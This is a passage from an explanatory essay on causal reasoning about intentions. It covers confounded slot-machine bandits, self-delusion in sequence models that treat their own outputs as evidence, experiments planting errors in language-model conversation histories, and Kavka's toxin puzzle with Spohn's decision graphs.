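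With only two machines, a suspicious gambler could still work out the answer by combining the two sources. Half of all gamblers are inclined towards M1, and they win on it 15% of the time. The trial average for M1 must therefore satisfy

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y | do(X = M1), I = M2]

which gives 0.45 for the unknown term.

This doesn't work with more machines, because each equation then has several unknowns. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20% of the time by following their inclinations and 40% by playing at random. For any one machine, these figures determine the sum of its win rates among the three groups inclined towards other machines, which is 1.40, but not the individual rates, which are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. A gambler who knew which machine had the 0.60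 rate for people with their inclination could win 60% of the time.

An agent can measure the missing rates by interrupting itself. Just before acting, it records which machine it was going to play, then plays one chosen at random. Over many rounds, this gives a separate randomised trial for each inclination. Forney and colleagues prove that the method estimates the counterfactual correctly for any number of options. The agent doesn't need to undo a play, because it records its intention before playing.

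A policy can take the intended action as its input and return the realised action without being circular, because the two are separate variables. Drawing the intention as its own node makes this easy to see.

### What the simulations found

The 2015 paper tested several standard bandit algorithms in the two-machine casino, and none did better than tossing a coin. It then compared three versions of Thompson sampling. This algorithm keeps a range of plausible win rates for each machine, draws one value from each range and plays the machine with the highest draw. Each simulation lasted 1,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 1,000 repetitions. Regret is how much less a player wins than someone who can see the hidden factors.

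The paper also includes a second set of payouts, for which M1 does better on the casino floor and M2 does better in the randomised trial. On the casino floor, gamblers who follow their inclinations win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2. In the trial, players assigned at random win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2. The best strategy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time overall.

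| Player | Regret in the casino | Regret with the second payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Separate estimates for each inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure is what the arithmetic predicts, since a player who ignores inclination wins 30% of the time instead of 45%, or about 150 fewer wins over 1,000 rounds. More practice does not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the regret as linear, meaning that this shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

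Around nine tenths of the improvement comes from treating the inclination as another observed variable, as the player in the middle row does. The causal version learns faster because it starts with records from the casino floor, which already show how well gamblers do when they follow their inclinations. It only has to learn what happens when they don't. It also favours whichever machine is ahead early on.

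Forney and colleagues added the inspectors' data as a third source. Each machine's trial average is a weighted average of its payout rates across all the inclinations, so the well-measured rates help estimate the others. Over 3,000 rounds in the four-machine casino, this reduced regret from 65.04 to 42.23.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

The casino method makes one kind of counterfactual measurable. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out which others can be measured, starting from the physical constraint that a person, or a round of play, can go through each causal process only once. A gambler can be inclined towards M1 and then play M2, because forming an inclination and receiving a payout are separate processes. But nobody can play the same round on both machines, so no experiment can measure how many gamblers would win on one and lose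 on the other.

Their general test is to list every variable that a quantity depends on and the conditions under which each variable has to arise. If the same variable appears under two conflicting conditions, an experiment cannot sample the quantity directly. Otherwise an experiment can, at least if the experimenter has every relevant means of intervening.

One such way is to change how a variable appears to a later process without changing the variable itself. Suppose auditors want to know whether an AI system that issues speeding tickets penalises red cars. Giving drivers red cars might change how they and other people drive. Recolouring the cars in the video footage instead changes the colour the system detects but not the driving.

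Raghavan and Bareinboim apply this idea to someone who wants to limit her use of a social media platform. Each evening she chooses between her phone and her computer, and the company may be exploiting her preferences. She stays within her limit 65% of the time by following her inclination, 70% by choosing at random and 75% by using the casino rule. She can reach 80% by noting her inclination, logging in on a random device to see which advert appears, and then deciding which device to use for the evening. The advert gives her a second clue about the hidden causes. They prove that no other strategy she could physically carry out would do better, and extend the result to a general class of bandit problems.

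It also reports that a standard learner does much worse in this example if it treats the inclination and the advert only as extra context. But in the casino, the learner that used inclination as context came close to the best result. The benefit of the causal treatment therefore seems to depend on the problem.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that quantities beyond the reach of experiments cannot be calculated from those within it without further assumptions about how the causal processes work. However, the data can still narrow the range of possible values. For example, the inspectors' trial alone shows only that between 0 and 30% of gamblers would win whichever of the two machines they played. Recording the gamblers' inclinations lowers the upper limit to 15%, since each inclination group wins only 15% of the time on one of the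 machines.

Other researchers have begun to use these results to plan experiments. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses the 2025 test to separate quantities that a trial could measure from those that researchers can only make assumptions about. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study bandits whose options include counterfactual actions. They require the experimenter's capabilities to be stated explicitly, because a precisely defined counterfactual may still be unavailable in practice.

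### Intended and received treatment in statistics

The statistician Philip Dawid makes a similar distinction between the treatment a patient is selected to receive, X*, and the treatment actually applied, X. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he calls X* an "intention to treat" variable and adds an indicator, F, which works like the extra parent that Pearl uses to represent interventions. When F = x, the patient receives x regardless of X*, but X* can still be evidence about the patient's health.

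In this notation, the casino quantity is E[Y | X* = M1, F = M2]. The formula refers only to things that can happen to one gambler in one round, so it doesn't need a second world.

But Dawid ultimately aims to remove the X* variables, because he considers the graphs without them sufficient for reasoning about interventions at a single point. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that his approach then cannot express the effect of treatment on the treated, which is how much a treatment helps the people who would have received it anyway. In the casino, an inspector could do without X* if he were interested only in the average gambler, but a gambler needs it to decide what to play.

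### When the inclination stops being informative

The rule requires an agent that is free to act against its inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* points out that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical.

The inclination must also keep arising from the same causes. The simulations guaranteed this by using a fixed formula to generate every player's inclination from the hidden factors. But real gamblers who go against their first impulse for months might make a habit of switching, until their first impulse is towards the better machine. Going against it would then take them back to the worse one.

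Suppose the impulse still follows the old pattern in a fraction q of rounds and is reversed in the rest. Going against it wins with probability

0.45q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.30q

When q is one half, the gambler does no better than by tossing a coin, and when q is zero, the gambler again wins 15% of the time. An agent that keeps updating its estimates could eventually discover the change, but its old records would mislead it until then.

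The same formula applies to gamblers who sometimes misread their inclinations. If they are right 90% of the time, they win 42% of their games, so imperfect introspection is still valuable. Ruth needed nearly 98% accuracy, but the gamblers, unlike her, act only on what they notice.

For a trained AI system, the link between inclination and hidden causes can be missing. A program that plays on behalf of gamblers might have learned from records of which machines people chose. It could pick M1 as often as they did without detecting either drunkenness or blinking lights. Its inclination would then be no evidence about the payouts, and it would win 30% of the time whether or not it followed that inclination. If it interpreted its own choices as though a person had made them, it would make the mistake behind the case of the prize and the frog.

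## The prize and the frog: a sequence model that learns from its own output

A sequence model is a program that predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models, the most familiar kind, predict words or parts of words. A sequence model can also act by predicting what a person would do next and having the system it controls do that. The action then becomes part of the series from which the model makes its next prediction.

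*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show how this goes wrong. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. A demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and opens that box. The model learns from many records of such games, which omit what the demonstrator knew. Then the model has to pick a box itself.

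### How a random pick turns into evidence

Let Θ be the box that holds the prize, A the box the player opens, and O what the player finds. The graph has the arrows Θ → A, Θ → O and A → O, so Θ is a hidden common cause of the act and the outcome.

While the demonstrator plays, the model predicts as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 beforehand. Once the demonstrator has opened box a, Bayes' rule gives

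P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)

For box 1, this is 0.5 × 1 if the prize is there and 0.5 × 0 if it isn't. The model therefore comes to assign probability 1 to the demonstrator finding the prize, and this prediction is always correct.

When the model plays, it still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it processes this pick as it would a demonstrator's, it again gives a prize a probability of 1. It would have done the same after picking box 2, yet it finds the prize in only half its games. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

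The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, so the factor P(a | θ) drops out and P(θ | do(a)) is simply P(θ):

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The same error occurs in a milder form when some demonstrators don't know where the prize is. If 60% know and the rest guess, the model predicts an 80% chance of getting the prize but still gets it only 50% of the time.

Picking at random does no harm in itself, because nobody could do better without information, but the agent's delusion can make its next decision worse. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the player, having picked a box, can give up 0.1 to look inside and switch if necessary. Looking first yields 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5 for opening the box straight away. An agent that acts on the deluded prediction expects 1 without looking, so it doesn't look. If it then finds a frog, it faces a record unlike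 any in its training data, which contain no frogs.

The model's pick doesn't depend on the hidden state, unlike a gambler's inclination in the casino. The arrow Θ → A exists in the demonstrators' games but not in the model's own.

This difference can't be inferred from the records alone. Suppose that in a second game, an assistant waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The records would look identical, with a prize in every opened box, but the arrow would now run from A to Θ, and a random pick would guarantee a prize. The model therefore needs the direction of the arrow as well as the data to predict the result of its own act.

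Conditioning and intervening agree when there is no hidden common cause, for instance because the demonstrators were guessing too. They also agree when the model can observe Θ before it acts, since Pearl's result about known parents then applies. Ortega and colleagues add that observations often reveal the hidden state indirectly, so they expect the problem to be negligible in many practical domains.

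### Repeated play

With more than one round, the results could in principle reveal a model's mistake. Ortega and colleagues test this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrators know which machine is best, but they carelessly play it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

After a machine has been played once, the two ways of updating are

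P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

With their numbers, the probability that the machine just played is the best one changes as follows:

| | Conditioning on the play | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| After a loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Under conditioning, the model becomes more confident that a machine is the best one even after playing it and losing. Demonstrators play the best machine six times as often as any particular other one, so playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best by six. A loss divides those odds by only three, so they still double.

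The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it played the same machine 19 times and won five times. With intervening, the model tried several machines in all three runs and ended up mostly playing the best one. Intervening is a form of Thompson sampling, the algorithm from the casino simulations.

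In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar five-option game for 2,000 rounds, varying how careless the demonstrators were and how reliable the feedback was. A learner that treated its past plays as a demonstrator's sometimes matched the demonstrators and sometimes failed completely, and a slight change in either setting could make the difference. When it failed, it kept repeating its first random choice, which was right in one game out of five. A learner that treated its plays as interventions succeeded wherever the feedback carried any information.

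The odds explain why the change is so abrupt. If the demonstrators had played the best machine 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5%, a play would multiply the odds by only 1.7. A loss would then outweigh it, and the learner would switch machines. Swamy and colleagues found that the flawed learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback when the demonstrators were careless. Skilled demonstrators are more dangerous to learn from here because their actions are stronger evidence of what they know.

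Engineers had already noticed this repetition, which they call latching, in driving systems that kept steering or braking as they had a moment before. Swamy and colleagues reproduced the problem with simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the demonstrator. A learner trained only on recordings performed worse when it had access to the last five time steps, even though they should have helped it work out the target.

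### Teaching a model to discount its own acts

The remedy is to enter past acts as interventions and past observations as conditions. The model should choose its next act from

P(next act | do(past acts), past observations)

Anyone who has the full causal model can calculate this by leaving out the factors P(a | θ). But a trained neural network is only a function from a record to a prediction. It has no causal arrow that an engineer could delete, so the training itself has to produce the right function.

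Ortega and colleagues propose a training game with a live demonstrator who can see the hidden state. It uses two kinds of signal:

- For observations, the model predicts what it will see and pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to what actually happened. They call this factual teaching.
- For acts, the model predicts what the demonstrator would do, draws its own act from that prediction and carries it out. The demonstrator then reveals what they would have done, and the model pays a penalty based on the probability it gave to *that* act. This is counterfactual teaching. The demonstrator's act plays no further part in the game, and only the model's own act enters the record.

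In the box game, the training records therefore contain picks that the model made without knowing where the prize was. After the model has picked box 1, the prize is there half the time, and the demonstrator would have picked box 1 half the time. A network that treated its own pick as evidence of where the prize is would incur higher penalties of both kinds. The paper proves that a sufficiently flexible network, trained until the penalties are as low as possible, predicts the interventional probabilities exactly.

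The method resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert says what to do in situations that the learner's own actions have led to. DAgger is meant to prepare the learner for situations the expert would never have got into, and it helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when there is a hidden common cause, the learner needs the live expert however good its predictions are.

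Learning from recordings alone is much harder. If the model picks box 2 where the recorded demonstrator picked box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Continuing with another recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day. Larger collections have the same flaw. Ortega and colleagues left the problem open in 2021. Swamy and colleagues later proved that a live expert is not always necessary. A learner that can practise in the real environment may eventually match the demonstrator if its observations gradually reveal the hidden state and it can recover from early mistakes.

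In a conversation, the same word can come from either party, so the model has to treat it as evidence if the user wrote it and as an intervention if the model did. Three items with two possible values each give 8 possible records, or 64 if each item can be either observed or performed. Ortega and colleagues compare keeping track of this difference with a mechanism that neuroscientists have proposed for the brain, in which the motor system sends a copy of each command to the sensory system. The sensory system can then discount sensations that the body causes itself, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

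### Further training on the model's own play

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study a less demanding remedy. They let the model play, record what happens and train it further on those records. Nobody has to reveal the hidden state, as long as it is independent of the model's actions and the recorded outcomes are real. In the box game, half of the new records would contain a frog, so the model would learn to assign a probability of one half to a prize.

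They define delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the demonstrator's choices given the hidden state s and the choices that the model predicts without it:

λ = D_KL( p(a | s) ‖ p(a) )

It is zero if the hidden state doesn't affect what demonstrators do. In the box game it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The experiment uses a padlock with 15 two-way switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change from game to game. The demonstrators know the whole code, so they flip only the switches that need flipping, and the lock opens. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learned from records of their play. It could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five, and after guessing, it predicted that the lock would open.

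For this test, Douglas and colleagues compared the model's predicted probability of success with the true one. The divergence was 1.3863, the value for a model that assigns probability 1 to success when the true probability is one in four. After further training on the model's own games, relabelled as failures whenever the lock had stayed shut, the divergence fell to 0.1773. The share of games the model won rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training improved its predictions much more than its play. The demonstrations were still valuable, because a model trained only on random play opened the lock in about 0.05% of games.

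The real outcomes in the new records matter. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model relearns its own delusions if its text simply goes back into its training data. Mixing demonstrations with records of the model's own games may also leave some of the error in place. If a training set for the box game held equal numbers of each, without marking who was playing, the model would assign a 75% probability to a prize.

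Douglas and colleagues also describe a related mistake in which the hidden common cause is the player's policy. In a three-round game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among people who play at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two thirds of all winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win for certain. It chooses its first card as though a worse player would choose the rest. The case of the swimmer, discussed later, involves the same kind of error.

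Repeatedly training the model on its own wins also fixes this. Its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy as long as the original players sometimes tried each move. When their model moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of further training raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Their measure of this second mistake didn't fall steadily, but the theory guarantees a fall only in the long run.

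### Tests on language models

These early experiments used small models and artificial games. For a language model, the hidden state would be whatever the people who wrote its training text knew or intended. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may continue as though Maxwell were known to be the author.

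Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which of two figures was the latitude of a given city, then gave it a chance to change its answer. The second prompt showed the first answer in some trials and hid it in others. Seeing the answer added no information about the city. When the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden (off by 0.001) and too high by 0.21 with the answer visible, and it never changed a visible answer. Across all trials, including those with advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

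Self-delusion predicts this pattern, but a learned preference for consistency could also produce it. Mere copying is a less likely explanation, because the model often abandoned a wrong answer in an easier task. The task was to pick the even number out of two, and when the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, the model abandoned it 74.5% of the time. That also fits the theory, since a model that can work out which number is even has little need to use its earlier answer as evidence.

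Past errors can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The score counted only whether the latest addition was correct, so an inherited wrong total did not lower the score by itself. Even so, the more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but less accurate after one with errors. This is consistent with Douglas and colleagues' claim that larger models would not fix self-delusion, because the flaw lies in the data.

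The model has all the information it needs, so the experiment doesn't directly test inference about a hidden state. If there is a hidden cause, it is more like the reliability of whoever is writing. Sinha and colleagues describe the effect as a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task over plausible continuation. This fits the idea that practice with real outcomes removes the delusion. But the models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped models that don't reason at length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites both results, that size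 doesn't help and that reasoning does, as the current state of knowledge.

Reasoning may not protect every model on every task. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the earlier turns of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (with a limited reasoning budget). Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and the models often repeated the planted mistake. Wrong suggestions from the user also lowered performance, so part of the effect does not depend on who wrote the text. Unlike a model's own earlier guess, though, a user's suggestion might reflect something the user knows.

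Nam and colleagues also experimented on small open models, planting errors in the conversation during reinforcement learning and rewarding the correct answer. This improved performance after a faulty history by 43–60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method is much like counterfactual teaching, because the record contains actions that don't indicate what is true, and the training signal comes from what the model should have done.

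## The toxin puzzle: a reward for the intention and not the act

Ruth's urge and the gamblers' inclinations matter because of their causes, but an intention can also matter because it has effects other than the act it leads to. The best-known example is a story by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, which Spohn retells with smaller sums.

One evening, a scientist offers Nora $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner detects whether she has the intention, and the payment depends only on the scanner's reading, not on whether she drinks the toxin.

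Nora would gladly accept a few hours of sickness for $10,000. But by noon the scan will be over, and she will gain nothing by drinking. She knows this before midnight, so it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to drink.

In the original story, *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) offers a million dollars and rules out the obvious tricks. Planning to intend now and change your mind after midnight doesn't work, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also forbids hypnosis, deliberately forgetting the facts, and outside incentives such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

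### Adding the decision to the graph

Spohn thinks ordinary graphs of the puzzle leave out its most important variable, the agent's decision. They contain action nodes, for what the agent can do, and occurrence nodes, for everything else. His reflexive decision graphs add decision nodes. The value of a decision node is a whole state of mind, made up of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. The decision node plays the same role as the intention node in the patient graph, but it also includes the agent's reasons.

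Each action node's only parent is a decision node, so the graphs cannot represent interference with the act, such as the ice under the mouse.

The rule also seems to deny that people change their minds. Spohn considers a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later decides just as firmly not to. He accepts that she made two real decisions. But the graph represents the agent's own view at the time of deciding, and someone who expects to decide the matter again later hasn't yet decided it.

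Spohn draws the toxin story in four ways. D stands for drinking, F for how Nora feels in the afternoon, C for the scanner's reading, R for the reward, and D* for her decision:

| Graph | Arrows | What it represents | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP1 | D → F, C → R | No decision node, and drinking has no link to the scan | Don't drink |
| TP1* | D* → D → F, C → R | Nora decides at noon | Don't drink |
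| TP2* | D* → D → F, D* → C → R | Nora decides before midnight | Drink |
| TP2 | D → F, D → C → R | No decision node, and an arrow runs from drinking to the scan | Drink |

Suppose the sickness is as bad for Nora as losing $1,000. In TP1 and TP1*, drinking leaves her $1,000 worse off whatever the scanner has read. In TP2*, deciding to drink is worth $9,000 to her ($10,000 − $1,000), and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. TP2 gives the same figures as TP2*, but it looks absurd, because drinking at noon cannot affect a scan made the previous midnight.

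### Where the backward arrow comes from

Spohn explains TP2 as the result of removing the decision node, D*, from TP2*. When a node is removed from a causal graph, the remaining variables are still correlated, so new arrows have to account for the correlations. If the removed node was a common cause of two others, the new arrow normally runs from the earlier one to the later one. The scan comes before the drinking, so removing D* produces the arrow C → D.

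The next step is to delete all arrows into the action node, as in Pearl's do-operation, because the agent sets the action herself. This would also remove C → D and leave TP1, in which there is no link between drinking and the scan.

To keep the link, Spohn changes the first step. When he removes a decision node, the new arrow always runs from the act to the decision's other effects, even if they happened earlier. This gives D → C, which he calls a "shadow arrow" and which remains after the deletion. It represents only the fact that the drinking and the reading have a common cause, not backward causation.

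He makes the change because he thinks timing shouldn't matter. If the scan had come after the drinking, the normal rule would have produced D → C, and this arrow would have survived. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so he thinks both should keep their arrow.

However, dropping the arrow in both cases would be just as consistent. If something forces Nora to drink, her earlier decision doesn't change, and neither does a reading of that decision, whenever it takes place. The figures for the two possible interventions in TP2* are very different:

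E[U | do(D = drink)] − E[U | do(D = don't drink)] = −1,000

E[U | do(D* = decide to drink)] − E[U | do(D* = decide against)] = 9,000

The shadow arrow gives the act a value that belongs to the decision. This does no harm while the decision is still open and the act is sure to follow from it. It would be a mistake if somebody else poured the toxin down Nora's throat, or if she reconsidered at noon.

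Removing the decision node also avoids a problem with self-knowledge. Spohn assumes, as Eells did, that agents know their own state of mind when they decide. But D* screens off drinking from the scan, just as Ruth's urge screened off smoking from the lesion. If Nora took her decision as known, drinking would give her no evidence about the scan, and she would have no reason to drink. Spohn therefore has her compare her options in the reduced graph, which doesn't contain the decision she is still making.

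He counts this as causal decision theory because every arrow in TP2* is an ordinary causal one. He defends taking one box in Newcomb's problem in the same way.

### Can Nora decide tonight?

The argument for drinking depends on TP2* being the right graph. It is the right graph only if Nora can decide before midnight, her decision has an effect besides the drinking, and she cannot reconsider once she has decided.

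People often decide what to do ahead of time. Spohn mentions going to bed with a plan for the next morning and choosing a holiday many months ahead. The philosopher Michael Bratman has built a theory of intention on this ability. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he says people need plans because they have too little time and attention to work everything out afresh, and because they can only coordinate their activities if they can predict what they will do.

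Kavka objects to this particular early decision. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act, meaning features or consequences of it that the agent values. If intentions were commands that people give themselves, he writes, Nora would only have to watch the clock and issue one at midnight. The reward gives her a strong reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention. Similarly, a large reward for believing something doesn't enable us to believe it without evidence.

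Rudy-Hiller (2019) says in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that most philosophers agree with Kavka that ordinary rational people could not form the intention just by deciding to, but disagree about why. Mele (1992) says in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that the puzzle raises questions about what an intentional action is and which intentions are rational.

Spohn describes the same difficulty with TP1*, in which Nora hasn't managed to decide by midnight. He answers that the scientist asked for an early decision, and the reward easily justifies one. This explains why deciding would be worthwhile, which Kavka never denied. Spohn still has to show that a reward for deciding can produce a real decision to drink.

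In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) locate the conflict by treating forming the intention as a separate move. Nora first chooses whether to intend to drink, and then whether to drink. The plan with the highest payoff is to intend to drink and then not drink, which brings the full reward without the sickness. But this plan is inconsistent, because it includes both an intention to take on a commitment and an intention to break it. The consistent plan, to intend to drink and then drink, has a lower payoff. Van Hees and Roy prove that some set of payoffs will produce this conflict wherever people can choose to form an intention and have another option when the time comes to act.

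### Can a decision have other effects?

Spohn says that his entire argument depends on this premise, but it is the least controversial of the three. The puzzle makes it true by stipulating the scanner. Outside the story, people reveal their intentions through facial expressions and gestures as well as through their acts.

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, borrows an example from golf. The follow-through of a swing happens after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect where the ball goes. But the intention to follow through changes how the golfer swings before the club meets the ball. A golfer who knows an injury will prevent the follow-through can't swing properly. The intention is a common cause of the good shot and the follow-through, just as Nora's decision is a common cause of the payment and the drinking.

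### Can she refuse to think again?

Spohn's remaining premise is the most demanding. To count as decided, Nora must intend to keep to her decision and refuse to reconsider it. She must not even consider that she might. At noon she walks into the room, picks up the glass and empties it without further thought.

The graph can't support this premise, because the rule of one decision per act already assumes it. Spohn grants that people sometimes decide the same matter twice. So Nora may well ask herself at noon why she should drink the toxin. If she does, she needs a reason to drink it.

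David Gauthier thinks she has one. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with two farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. One farmer's crops ripen first, and once they are harvested, he has nothing to gain by returning the help. If he always picks whatever is best from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help, so he harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well people's lives go when they use them, counting the benefits of actions they make possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.

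Under Gauthier's rule, an agent who has made a commitment chooses the best action compatible with it, as long as she will still be better off than if she had never committed herself. If Nora drinks, she ends up with 9,000, compared with nothing if she had never formed the intention, so Gauthier would have her drink.

He supports this with a version of the story in which you can be tied to a couch before midnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight in the morning. The million dollars would be worth a miserable night and a day of illness. Deciding to drink gets the same money without the miserable night, so he thinks it must be rational too.

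The comparison supports making a binding arrangement, but it doesn't settle what to do without one, because Nora still has a choice at noon and the person on the couch has none at eight in the morning. Gauthier expects opponents to reply that forming the intention is rational but drinking is not. He answers that rationality would then defeat its own purpose, since rational people would have to outwit themselves to get the money. He thinks it mad not to be "the sort of person who would drink", though his opponents think it mad to drink the toxin.

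Bratman disagrees, even though his theory gives intentions a good deal of stability. Hinchman (2017) explains in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* that Bratman asks how the agent will look back on carrying out the plan. Someone who plans an early run may want to stay in bed at six but expects to be glad by evening that she went, which gives her a reason to stick to the plan. If Nora drinks, she can expect to spend the afternoon regretting it, because she could have kept the money and stayed well.

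Gauthier compares drinking with never having formed the intention (9,000 against 0), while Bratman compares it with dropping the plan at noon (9,000 against 10,000). Bratman's comparison seems the better guide at noon, because Nora can still drop the plan then but can't undo the intention she formed the night before. But if she knows that night that she will reason this way, she can't expect to drink, and she probably loses the reward. If she follows Gauthier's rule, she avoids this loss, but at noon she has to do something she can see is worse for her.

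Spohn describes Nora as drinking without further thought, but this probably does not avoid the dispute. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that it can be rational to stick to a plan without reconsidering it if this comes from generally useful habits. But he limits this defence to avoid an analogue of "rule-worship", which means following a rule in a case where breaking it would plainly do more good. A habit of not reopening decisions saves time and makes people predictable. In Nora's case, though, a moment's thought would save her hours of sickness, so a sensible habit would probably allow her to reconsider.

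Other philosophers have also criticised Gauthier's solution. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution*, points out that Nora's reason to drink must outweigh her reasons not to. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier's solution and a related one by Edward McClennen, and examines the lessons Kavka drew.

### A desire that causes cancer

Spohn agrees that Ruth should smoke in the usual story. He tests his approach on the variant in which the desire to smoke *itself* causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. The desire is then a common cause of smoking and cancer, so the graph has the same shape as TP2*. Spohn says a rational person who knew this would not have the desire and therefore would not smoke.

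Take Ruth's figures again (100 for cancer, 10 for smoking), but suppose that smoking is worth nothing to people without the desire, and that the desire raises the chance of cancer from 0.1 to 0.5:

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Has the desire | −40 | −50 |
| Doesn't have it | −10 | −10 |

Ruth is better off without the desire, as Spohn says. But if she already has it and can't get rid of it, she should smoke, because abstaining would leave her 10 worse off without lowering her risk of cancer.

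Removing the desire from the graph would leave a shadow arrow from smoking to cancer, which would wrongly imply that she should abstain. Spohn's method is therefore a good guide only if the common cause is still open to choice. A desire often isn't open to choice, and at noon neither is the decision Nora made the night before. She can still change her mind about drinking, but the scanner's reading is already fixed.

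### A scanner that makes mistakes

Kavka and Spohn assume a scanner that their characters can rely on. A fallible scanner has only a partial view of the intention. Suppose it is right with probability p, whether or not Nora intends to drink. Let M be the reward and T the cost of the sickness, and suppose that she always does what she intends. Her expected results are then

intending to drink: pM − T

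not intending to drink: (1 − p)M

The intention pays if p is greater than 1/2 + T/(2M). With a reward of 10,000, the required accuracy depends on the sickness as follows:

| Cost of the sickness | Accuracy above which the intention pays |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 4,000 | 70% |
| 6,000 | 80% |
| 9,000 | 95% |

At a cost of 1,000, the scanner needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss for the intention to bring a net gain. At a cost of 10,000 or more, the intention brings no net gain, even with a perfect scanner.

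A single accuracy figure is not enough if the scanner makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. In general, intending to drink is worthwhile if the chance of a "yes" reading is higher with the intention than without it by more than T/M. Suppose a scanner gives a "yes" reading for 95% of people who intend to drink and 90% of people who don't. The difference is only 5 percentage points, and Nora needs more than 10, so she does better not to intend to drink.

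Wapner analyses a more complicated version with a lie detector, in which people state their intentions and may lie. In his example, the reward is $1,000,000, the sickness costs $100,000, and the detector catches 80% of lies and accepts 90% of true statements. Intending to drink and saying so is worth $800,000 on average. Without the intention, the best option is to lie, which is worth $200,000 on average. He cites estimates that real lie detectors are right 70–80% of the time, so the experiment would be feasible, though he knows of nobody who has tried it. He still thinks that a rational person couldn't adopt the model's best strategy, for Kavka's reason.

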